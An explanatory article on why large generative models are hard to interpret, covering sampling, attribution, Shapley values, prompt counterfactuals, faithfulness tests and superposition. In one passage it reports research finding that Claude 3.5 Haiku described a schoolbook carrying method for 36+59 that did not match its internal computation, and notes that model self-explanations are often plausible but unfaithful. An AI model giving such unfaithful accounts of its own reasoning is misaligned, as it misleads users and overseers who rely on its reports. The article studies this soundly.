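# Why large generative models are hard to interpret, and how interpretability research priorities change

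## What it means to explain a generative model's output

A generative model produces new content, such as text, images or program code, after learning patterns from a large collection of examples. ChatGPT and Claude are built around generative models for text, and Midjourney is one for images. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, describes the arrival of generative models as a step from AI that recognises things to AI that makes them. Interpretability is the research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, says such explanations can expose errors and bias and help users decide how far to rely on an answer. They are hard to get because the steps that lead from a request to an answer were produced by training, as a very large set of numbers, and not written down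 by a person.

### How a model produces text and images

A text model, or large language model, works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For example, the smallest Meta model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. It replaces each token of the prompt with a list of 4,096 numbers and passes these lists through 32 layers, each of which updates them in two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between positions, so the list for the word "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. The second step, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), computes 14,336 intermediate numbers from each position's list separately and uses them to update that list.

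Each of those intermediate numbers comes from one neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its incoming numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The weights are parameters, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every prompt. The result is an activation, which the network computes for a particular input. The small Llama model has about 459,000 neurons, so it computes about 4.6 million neuron activations for a ten-token prompt before producing the first new word.

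After the last layer the model compares the list at the final position with a stored list for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token v a score z_v. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out how the scores become probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. The network outputs this full table of probabilities, and a separate step, called sampling, picks one token from it. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability, so a token with probability 0.45 is picked 45 percent of the time. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens, and a temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. Most chat systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling. The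 program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds a little random noise to a real picture, perhaps a thousand times, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to undo one such step at a time. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise with each pass until an image is left. If the network also receives a caption at every step, the user's words can steer the result. For a colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each pass revises about 3.1 million numbers.

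### Why there is no design to read

The parameters start out as random numbers. A training program feeds the model passages of text and checks what probability the model gave to each token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens: a probability of 0.45 costs about 0.80, and a probability of 0.9 only about 0.11. Gradient descent then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

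new θ = old θ − η × ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for a small step size. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the model repeats this prediction exercise trillions of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers then train the model further on selected examples and with rewards for good answers. This further training adjusts the same parameters.

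Developers write source code that specifies a model's layers and training loop, but the code would be the same whether the model learned to add by carrying digits or in some other way. The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it does not favor internal structure that a person could follow. Different arrangements of the parameters can also produce the same behavior. Swapping two neurons in a layer together with their connections, for example, moves the parameters without changing what the model does, so Aboulalaâ warns against treating training as recovering one true set of parameters. Martin Wattenberg, a researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that developing models resembles growing a tomato plant, which one can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

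A hand-written spam filter is easier to explain than a neural network because each of its scores is attached to a condition that a person can look up, while a network's numbers have no such conditions attached. Kettler's *Writing and Testing New Rules* explains how to write rules for SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter. A rule has a name, a pattern to look for, a score and a line of description. One example rule takes a point off the spam score of any message that comes from a certain newsletter address and contains the words "Monthly Sales Figures". The filter adds up the scores of the rules that match and compares the total with a threshold. If it blocks a message by mistake, its report lists the rules responsible, and the owner can read and change them. SpamAssassin's developers set the scores of the standard rules with an optimisation program, but a person can still look up the condition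 behind each score.

Anyone who has a model's parameters, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama 3, can read every parameter, record every activation for any prompt, and change either to see what happens. People who use a closed model through a company's website see little more than its outputs. Quanta Magazine compares the available data to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". In Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, uses the term "glass box" because everything inside is visible but researchers do not yet know what it means. Examining neurons one by one is of limited help, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. This may be because the network stores more features, meaning properties of the input or computation that it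 represents internally, than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis).

### Three explanations of one sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). It answered 95. Someone who asks why may want to know which parts of the prompt mattered, what computation ran inside the network, or how the model explains its answer.

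Input attribution scores each token in the prompt for its influence on the output. The simplest methods that Sun describes delete or replace one token at a time and measure how much the output changes. Others use gradients, or fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around the given input. In the sum 36 + 59, changing 59 to 58 would change the answer of a model that adds correctly from 95 to 94, so both numbers should get high scores, as should the plus sign. Such scores can be valuable for a long document because they can show which sentence influenced the answer. They reveal very little about the sum, since any system that adds correctly, even a pocket calculator, would get the same scores. Scores for single tokens also miss the joint effects of tokens. The last digit of 95, for example, depends on the 6 and the 9 together. For cases like this, Sun discusses methods that score pairs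 of tokens or of whole phrases.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's outputs by the computations inside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from attribution, which measures the influence of inputs, whereas mechanistic work looks for the circuits and algorithms that turn those inputs into behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features, few of them active at any one time and many with a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model computed 36 + 59, and found two parallel pathways. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other computes the last digit exactly, using a feature that responds to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they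 give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

A tracing like this is a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing parts of the model. The researchers noticed that the "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the correct year was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. So the feature affects the original model's output, at least in this case.

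Other models seem to add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helices of the two numbers, a method they call the "Clock" algorithm. Input scores would hardly distinguish these models from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or any of the four from the calculator.

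When asked how it had got the answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation again for this longer conversation and found the same features behind the 95 as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this mismatch may arise because the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them. More generally, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the explanations that models give for their decisions are often plausible but may have no relation to the computation behind them.

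Which of these explanations is useful depends on its purpose. The carrying explanation is a valid derivation, so a pupil can use it to check that 95 is right, but it is a poor guide to the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, and can make that mistake only when the last digits add up to ten or more. A model that relies on a rough estimate could be off by ten in either direction, even on sums that need no carrying.

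### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a distinction that researchers still use between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that actually produced the output. Confusing the two can do harm. In the paper's example, a judge receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may weigh reasons that played no part in the prediction.

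Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights show what the model used. Sun therefore treats usefulness as a separate quality from plausibility and faithfulness. In Sun's comparison of three types of highlight, those that link whole phrases did best on most measures, but they showed a trade-off between one measure of faithfulness and agreement with the passages that human readers had marked.

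Tests of faithfulness therefore check an explanation against the model rather than the reader's opinion. To test a highlight, researchers remove the highlighted words and see whether the model's confidence drops, or keep only those words and see whether the answer stays the same. To test a written explanation, they can insert a word into the input that changes the answer, then see whether the explanation mentions it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general condition that a check must be able to refute the explanation. It cites a blunt check from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in which researchers replace the model's parameters with random numbers. If a method still gives the same explanations, it explains nothing about the model.

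These tests are indirect because nobody has a true account of the computation to compare an explanation with. Deleting words can also leave an input so odd that the model's reaction to it means little. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation that simplifies a computation has to leave part of it out. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of simply judging it faithful or unfaithful. The faithfulness of the two pathways behind 36+59 is also a matter of degree. The pathways belong to a substitute network that only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers account for the difference between the networks with error terms that they cannot interpret. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

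## Why long, sampled outputs resist explanation

People usually ask generative models for outputs much longer than the two-digit answer to 36 + 59. A spam filter chooses between two labels, so its output carries at most one bit of information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to log₂(100,000) bits, or about 16.6, so a 500-token essay can carry up to about 8,300. Schneider notes that even classifiers with very many classes rarely produce more than a few dozen bits, while a generated text or picture can contain thousands or millions.

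The figure of 8,300 bits is an upper limit that a model would reach only by giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability at every step. At most points in a text, nearly all tokens are implausible. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step, called the "branching factor" B. A text of N tokens is then one of about B^N plausible texts and carries N × log₂ B bits. The paper reports that alignment, the further training that makes a model helpful and well behaved, lowers the branching factor. But even with a branching factor of 2, a 500-token essay would carry 500 bits.

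"Why this output?" can mean several different questions. Someone reading a generated essay on rent control may want to know why it mentions one city and leaves out another, why the tone is gloomy, or why the costs come before the benefits, and each question can have a different answer. Schneider thinks it is nearly impossible for a user to take in the reasons for every detail, so somebody has to choose which property of the output to explain.

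### Dividing the credit among the words of a prompt

Input attribution needs a number that it can divide among the words of the prompt. For a spam filter that number is the probability of "spam". For an essay there is no obvious candidate. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the probability of the whole response. Their score for the token at position i is

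A_i = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The denominator is the average probability of the response over every token that could stand at position i, with more weight on tokens that fit the rest of the prompt. A high score means the actual token made the response much more likely. The score covers the response as a whole, so it does not separate a word's effect on tone from its effect on content.

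Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, compare meanings instead. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease, then asked again with some symptoms left out. A second model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar each new list was to the original answer's. That similarity is the score v(S) for the set S of symptoms still in the prompt.

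The quickest way to use such a score is to remove one word at a time and credit each word with the resulting drop, but these credits are distorted when words act together. Suppose the score is 1 if the answer is about New York and 0 otherwise, and the model needs both "New" and "York" to produce such an answer. Removing either word lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each word gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2 even though the score was only 1. If instead the prompt asks for a "sad, gloomy" story and either adjective would be enough, removing just one doesn't change the score, so both get zero credit.

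The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing winnings among players, avoids both problems by trying each word in every possible company:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words in the prompt, and the sum runs over every set S of words that does not include word i. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the words in S arrive before word i if the words arrive in random order. The second bracket is the change in score when word i joins the set. "York" adds nothing if it arrives before "New" and adds 1 if it arrives after, so its value is ½, as is the value of "New". The credits now add up to the difference between the score for the full prompt and the score for an empty one, a property called efficiency. Words that contribute equally get equal credit, and a word that never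 changes the score gets none.

The method requires a lot of computation because the model must be run on every subset of the prompt's words. A 20-word prompt has 2^20, or 1,048,576, subsets, which would take about 12 days at one second per run. A 30-word prompt would need about a billion runs. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies the method to language models that assess risk from financial text, still lists the computation required as a notable limitation.

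Researchers therefore approximate the full calculation. Leaving out one word at a time takes 21 answers for a 20-word prompt. Other methods test a random selection of subsets. Naudot and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which computes Shapley values for three neighbouring items at a time while keeping the rest of the prompt in place. This takes at most 144 answers for 20 items. In tests with four to ten symptoms, the sliding window agreed with the full calculation more consistently than leaving out single symptoms did, and its running time grew roughly linearly with the number of symptoms instead of exponentially. But it loses some of the full calculation's guarantees. In a four-item example that the researchers constructed, the credits added up to 1.25 instead of 2.

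### One answer or all the possible answers

Shapley's guarantees also depend on the same prompt always getting the same score, which does not hold when a model samples its words. The credits add up correctly only because the score of each intermediate set is added once and subtracted once. If the program queries the model again each time, the two scores can differ and fail to cancel. Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee by storing the first answer for each set and reusing it, but warn that users may then think the model is less random than it is. Averaging over many answers makes the credits more stable but does not restore the guarantee, and the credits then describe the average answer rather than a single one.

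Researchers can choose to explain either a particular output or the model's tendency to produce outputs of that kind. If a token with a probability of 0.45 came up, the prompt and the parameters explain the probability, but the token's selection was also a матter of random sampling. In a long text, these chance selections build on one another. A story that happens to name its dog Ghost in the first line may turn into a ghost story. Explaining that particular story requires mentioning the chance choice of name, which is unnecessary when explaining why the prompt tends to produce sad stories.

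*Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review of 63 articles, argues that an explanation should account for the whole distribution of plausible outputs rather than justify a single one. Such an explanation is more useful to a developer who wants to know how a system behaves in general than to a person who wants to understand the particular answer they received.

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, whether to interview an applicant for a mid-level IT job. On eight prompts chosen because the model's answers varied, it answered yes in 46.3 percent of runs on average, so an applicant it rejected might well have got an interview on another run. To find out what influenced the decision, the researchers generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, restarted the model after each sentence, and grouped similar sentences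 together. They then compared how often the answer was yes before and after each kind of sentence. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified pushed the answer strongly towards no, and mentioning a strength unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often made a yes less likely too. A rejected applicant could learn from this analysis which step in the reasoning tends to lead to rejection, but not that the step was inevitable.

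### Changing the prompt until the output changes

A bank can explain why it refused a loan by telling the customer that it would have approved one $16,000 smaller. This is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, adapt the idea to generated text. An essay has no single decision to reverse, so they pick one property, such as negative sentiment, and use a separate classifier to score the output for it. Because running the same prompt again might change the result, they run each prompt many times and combine the scores.

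Their example is the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Over 100 runs of GPT-2, an early language model, the stories were negative on average, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average sentiment rose above zero, though a fair number of stories were still negative. So "horrible" counts as the explanation for the negative average. If the researchers had asked what would make very negative stories rare, they would have got a different explanation or none.

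The search program first replaces each word of the prompt in turn with underscores, runs the altered prompt 10 times (100 times for rare properties) and records the score. Any word whose removal brings the score below a chosen threshold counts as an explanation. The program then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, and skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. For long prompts, it can hide whole sentences instead of words.

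Goethals and colleagues tested this on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the smaller OLMo 2. In one study the models wrote news stories from real headlines, and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. The headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" led to right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs with each model. For Llama, hiding "RFK" reduced the number of right-leaning stories to 3. For OLMo, hiding "Trump" left none, but hiding the word "to" left only 1.

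"To" is not a political word, so hiding it may have changed the story only by disrupting the headline. Ten runs is also a small sample. A headline that produces right-leaning stories 60 percent of the time will score 4 or less out of 10 in about one batch in six, even with its wording unchanged. With a dozen words to test, the program could easily find an explanation or two by chance.

Better evidence comes from headlines that played no part in the search. The researchers took the 20 words most often found responsible, relative to their frequency, and chose 100 new headlines in which these words were common. The classifier rated 49.8 percent of OLMo's stories for these headlines as right-leaning, compared with 38.3 percent for 100 random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", lowered the figure to 31.4 percent. So the words matter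 beyond the headlines used in the search. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the stories' slant, because a story is likely to repeat names from its headline and the classifier may react to the names themselves.

The other two studies gave weaker results. In the second, 0.6 percent of OLMo's responses to a standard set of test prompts were toxic. New prompts built around words from the explanations raised this to 3.0 percent, but prompts built around any words from the worst prompts raised it to 2.3 percent, and results varied so much from case to case that the difference means little. In the third study, rewording the sentences the method identified lowered the negative sentiment of OLMo's stories from 0.39 to 0.28, while rewording random sentences lowered it to 0.31.

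If a model leans one way whatever the prompt, a search for wording that changes this will find nothing. Goethals and colleagues consider even that result informative, since it suggests that the cause is in the model rather than the prompt.

### Fitting a simple model to the changes

SMILE (Statistical Model-agnostic Interpretability with Local Explanations) gives every word in the prompt a weight, whereas a counterfactual search looks for the few words that reverse a result. Both methods need only a model's outputs. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, extends SMILE to generated text and instruction-based image editing.

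The method makes many versions of the prompt with different words missing and runs them all. It measures how far each output has moved from the original one, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total effort needed to turn one collection of points into another. For text the points represent the meanings of words. For pictures they come from DINOv2, a vision model whose numbers reflect what a picture shows more than the colours of its pixels. The method then looks for the word weights θ that minimise

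Σ_j w_j (θ₀ + θ · z_j − Δ_j)²

where z_j records which words version j kept, Δ_j is how far its output moved, and w_j is larger for versions closer to the original prompt. This is an ordinary weighted straight-line fit. The weights θ become a heatmap over the prompt, with the most influential words in the darkest colour.

The method suits image editing well. Given the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the editing program Instruct-Pix2Pix produced snow only when the prompt included "snowing", and the method gave that word the largest weight. Dehghani marked in advance which words in each instruction ought to matter, then measured how often they outranked the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the image editors, Instruct-Pix2Pix scored 0.89 across ten instructions, Img2Img-Turbo 0.84 and Diffusers-Inpaint 0.44. On text, GPT and Llama each scored 0.84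 and Claude scored 0.88.

These scores show that the heatmaps match a person's expectations, which makes them plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. Faithfulness is better judged by how well the linear fit reproduces the model's behaviour, and the results for text are modest. When Dehghani used 32 altered versions of the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the fit explained about 70 percent of the variation in outputs for all three language models. With 256 versions, it explained 43 percent for GPT, 27 percent for Claude and 24 percent for Llama. A six-word prompt has only 64 subsets of words, so Dehghani could have computed exact Shapley values for the same effort.

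The explanations could also be fragile. Dehghani added a few meaningless symbols to the end of each prompt and compared the words marked as important before and after. The overlap, as a share of all the words in either set, was 0.85 for the picture editors, 0.62 for GPT, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude. Some of the lower overlap may come from the language models themselves, which can react to stray symbols or sample a different answer. Deleting words also leaves odd inputs such as "Transform the to it", and Dehghani acknowledges that a model may make something up in response. Sixty altered prompts took about three minutes with GPT and twenty minutes with Instruct-Pix2Pix.

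### What has become easier and harder since 2024

Schneider's 2024 survey lists eight reasons why generative models are harder to explain than earlier AI. Outsiders cannot see inside commercial models. Outputs often emerge over several rounds of interaction. The models and the systems around them are more complex, and so are the outputs. Explanations are hard to evaluate, and users are more varied. Explanations can also be biased or offensive, and a model that explains itself may invent things or reason badly.

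The problem of bad reasoning has eased the most, since models reason far better than they did in 2024, but better reasoning does not make their accounts of themselves faithful. Outputs have become more complex because many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models had to count things and return a single whole number. On prompts larger than they could handle reliably, a typical correct answer still took about 2,100 tokens of reasoning. Every method in this section runs the model repeatedly, so each needs more compute when the reasoning is longer.

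Evaluation has improved little. *Explainable Generative AI* found no standard way of testing explanations across its 63 articles, and the gap between a marked-up list of keywords and a trial on fresh headlines shows how much the choice of test can matter. A heatmap over a prompt may also fall short of what lawmakers intended in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. As Goethals and colleagues point out, the article gives people significantly harmed by certain decisions that rest on high-risk AI systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations".

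Conversations are harder to explain than responses to single prompts. To test whether a user's first message shaped the model's tenth reply, a researcher would have to change that message and replay the conversation, but the user would probably have written different messages in between. Explanations can also change the conversation they describe. Schneider cites a study of price negotiations in which people asked a language model for its decision criteria and then used them to get a better deal.

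When a system can search the web, the user's words are only part of the prompt. A separate program runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, perhaps with an instruction to base the answer on them. If a false claim came from one of those pages, an attribution limited to the user's words would miss the source. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a way to find the responsible passage in a long input without scoring every combination of passages. It scores groups of passages, keeps the best few groups, splits them and repeats until each group holds one passage. The paper proves that, if the search keeps enough groups at each step, it finds the right passages in two idealised cases, one where any of them is enough to produce the output and one where all of them are required.

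Tools such as calculators and code interpreters make some questions about a model's output easier to answer. If a model writes a short program to work out a sum, anyone with the log can read the program and check it. But it is as hard as before to explain why the model chose to write that program and how it interpreted the result.

Access to models has improved in some ways and worsened in others. On 7 December 2025 Goethals and colleagues counted 300,930 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, so researchers have many whose internals they can study. But the makers of the most widely used commercial models keep the parameters and training data private, partly for commercial reasons. Anthropic's researchers could trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, but an outsider could not repeat the tracing on that model. Even Shilpika and colleagues' score, which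 doesn't use the network's internal workings, requires token probabilities, which are easy to get from a model on one's own computer but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. SMILE and prompt counterfactuals still work on commercial models, but they require paying for extra runs.

Some providers show only a paraphrased summary of a model's reasoning text, as *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* notes, so outsiders cannot examine the original. When the training data is also closed, a reader who suspects that a paragraph closely follows an existing document cannot check whether the model was trained on it.

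## Why a single neuron can seem to mean several things

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues used it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Language models seemed to have even more of these neurons. Some neurons in language models respond to French text and little else, but others respond to half a dozen word sequences with no visible connection.

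There are two main explanations for why neuron 4e:55 responds to both cat faces and car fronts. One is that the network has more features to store than it has neurons, and these two can share a neuron because they rarely appear together. In that case, the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly reveal little about the network, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study them, usually by training a second network called a sparse autoencoder. The other explanation is that cat faces and car fronts have something in common that researchers missed, in which case they can study the neurons directly.

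### How five features fit into two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explored the first explanation with networks small enough to work through by hand. The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature, such as "floppy ear" or "mentions a certain famous person". Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When S is close to 1 the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs. The network compresses the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to recover the originals:

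h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of parameters with one column per feature. Column W_i is an arrow in m-dimensional space, and an active feature i moves h along that arrow. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by the importance I_i of each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

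Putting the two steps together gives the output for a single feature:

x′_i = ReLU( Σ_j (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

If the arrows have length 1, W_i · W_j is the cosine of the angle between them. When two arrows are at right angles, the cosine is zero and their features don't affect each other. But a space with m dimensions has room for only m arrows at right angles to each other, and any further arrow can't be at right angles to all of them.

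Elhage and colleagues trained such a network on five features with only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions, is called superposition.

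Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72° apart and have an overlap of cos 72°, or about 0.31. Arrows two corners apart have an overlap of cos 144°, or about −0.81. The outputs below are for offsets of zero, with features A to E in order around the pentagon.

| Features active at strength 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
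| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active alone, the network recovers it exactly and adds a faint false signal for its two neighbours. The other two features would get −0.81, but ReLU sets that to zero. When A and C are active together, the strongest output is for B, which is not in the input. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this kind of error with a pair of neurons that stores five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together could look like "apple". When all five features are active at full strength, the arrows cancel out, so the network cannot distinguish this input from an empty one.

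The pentagon therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is active in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the rest, about 4.8 percent of inputs contain exactly one feature and only about 0.1 percent contain two or more. If each is instead active in half of inputs, 81 percent contain two or more.

If all five features are equally important and each is active with a small probability p, dropping three of them gives an average squared error of about 3 × p × 1/3, or p, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. In the pentagon, each active feature causes two false signals of 0.31 times its strength, so the error is 5 × p × (2 × 0.31²)/3, or about 0.32p. A small negative offset reduces the error further by cutting off faint signals. With an offset of −0.1, the squared error for one feature at full strength falls from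 0.19 to 0.10, even though the feature comes out as 0.9 instead of 1.

Without ReLU, the signals of −0.81 would remain and the same pentagon would have a squared error of 2.5p, so dropping three features would be better. This is why the linear networks that Elhage and colleagues trained for comparison never used superposition. Dropping features also adds less error when they are always active, because the network can output their average value of 0.5 with a mean squared error of only 1/12 each, while overlapping arrows would interfere on every input.

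Some arrangements fall between representing two features and representing five. In a larger experiment with 20 features in five dimensions, as sparsity increased, the networks first put pairs of features on opposite arrows, beginning with the less important features. When only one feature of a pair is active, the other gets a negative signal, which ReLU removes, so the two interfere only when both are active. More complicated shapes appeared at higher sparsity.

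Random directions overlap less in wider networks. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of the small Llama model, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. But if 100 random directions are active at full strength, their overlaps typically add up to a false signal of about 0.16 on another direction. So a network can store many more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a small share of them are active at once.

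In the pentagon, the first of the two numbers in h rises for A, B and E and falls for C and D, so on its own it seems to respond to a mixture of things. Rotating the whole pentagon would change the mixture without changing the loss. Real neurons are different because each applies its nonlinear function separately, which gives its axis a special role and can make features more likely to line up with it. Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition may still occur in such neurons, and showed that a small network can compute absolute values with features in superposition. But they thought it very unclear how far their results would carry over to real networks.

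### Mixed responses without superposition

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

Features may be at right angles to each other but not lined up with the neurons. For example, if two features in a two-dimensional space are each at 45° to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features. Each neuron then looks mixed, even though there are no more features than dimensions and the features don't interfere with each other. Rotating the axes to line up with the features would separate them completely.

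A network may also represent a feature along a curve instead of a straight line. For example, the helix that some language models use for numbers could make a neuron respond to 7, 17 and 27 but not to the numbers in between. Third, the meaning may lie in a pattern across several neurons, with no separate feature for each concept. The top bar of a digital clock display is lit for 0, 2, 3 and 5 but not for 1 or 4, and looking for a concept that 0, 2, 3 and 5 share would be a mistake.

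A neuron can also seem to mean several things because the observer lacks the concept that connects them. In a comment on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines a neuron that is more active when a physical system is warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy might call the neuron polysemantic, although it tracks only entropy.

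### The V-shaped contour and the case against arbitrary packing

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that 4e:55 had always been a case of this last kind, withdrawing an explanation he had helped popularize. After looking again at the familiar pictures of cats and cars, he concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

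The extra pictures matter because a clever person can find something in common between almost any two things. "V shape" accounts for the flames and pool tables, which "cats and cars" does not. A more demanding test would use bare V shapes and cat faces with their outlines rounded off.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition to him and Olah in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published example with the right structure.

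Cammarata attributes most neurons that still look mixed to recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones during training. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last stages might call the combination arbitrary. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali revealed the connection there too.

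Comparing networks of different sizes can help distinguish the two accounts. If networks pack unrelated features into the same neuron to save space, smaller networks should have more neurons that do this. If neurons generalise, smaller networks should have neurons for broader categories, such as one for cars where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts but remained interpretable, as the second account predicts.

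In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames a design that made deep layers learn badly, and weak tools that made them look even worse. With later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. This is good evidence against a shortage of neurons having made them hard to interpret in that network. But an image classifier is a limited guide to a language model, which has to represent grammar, facts and steps of reasoning.

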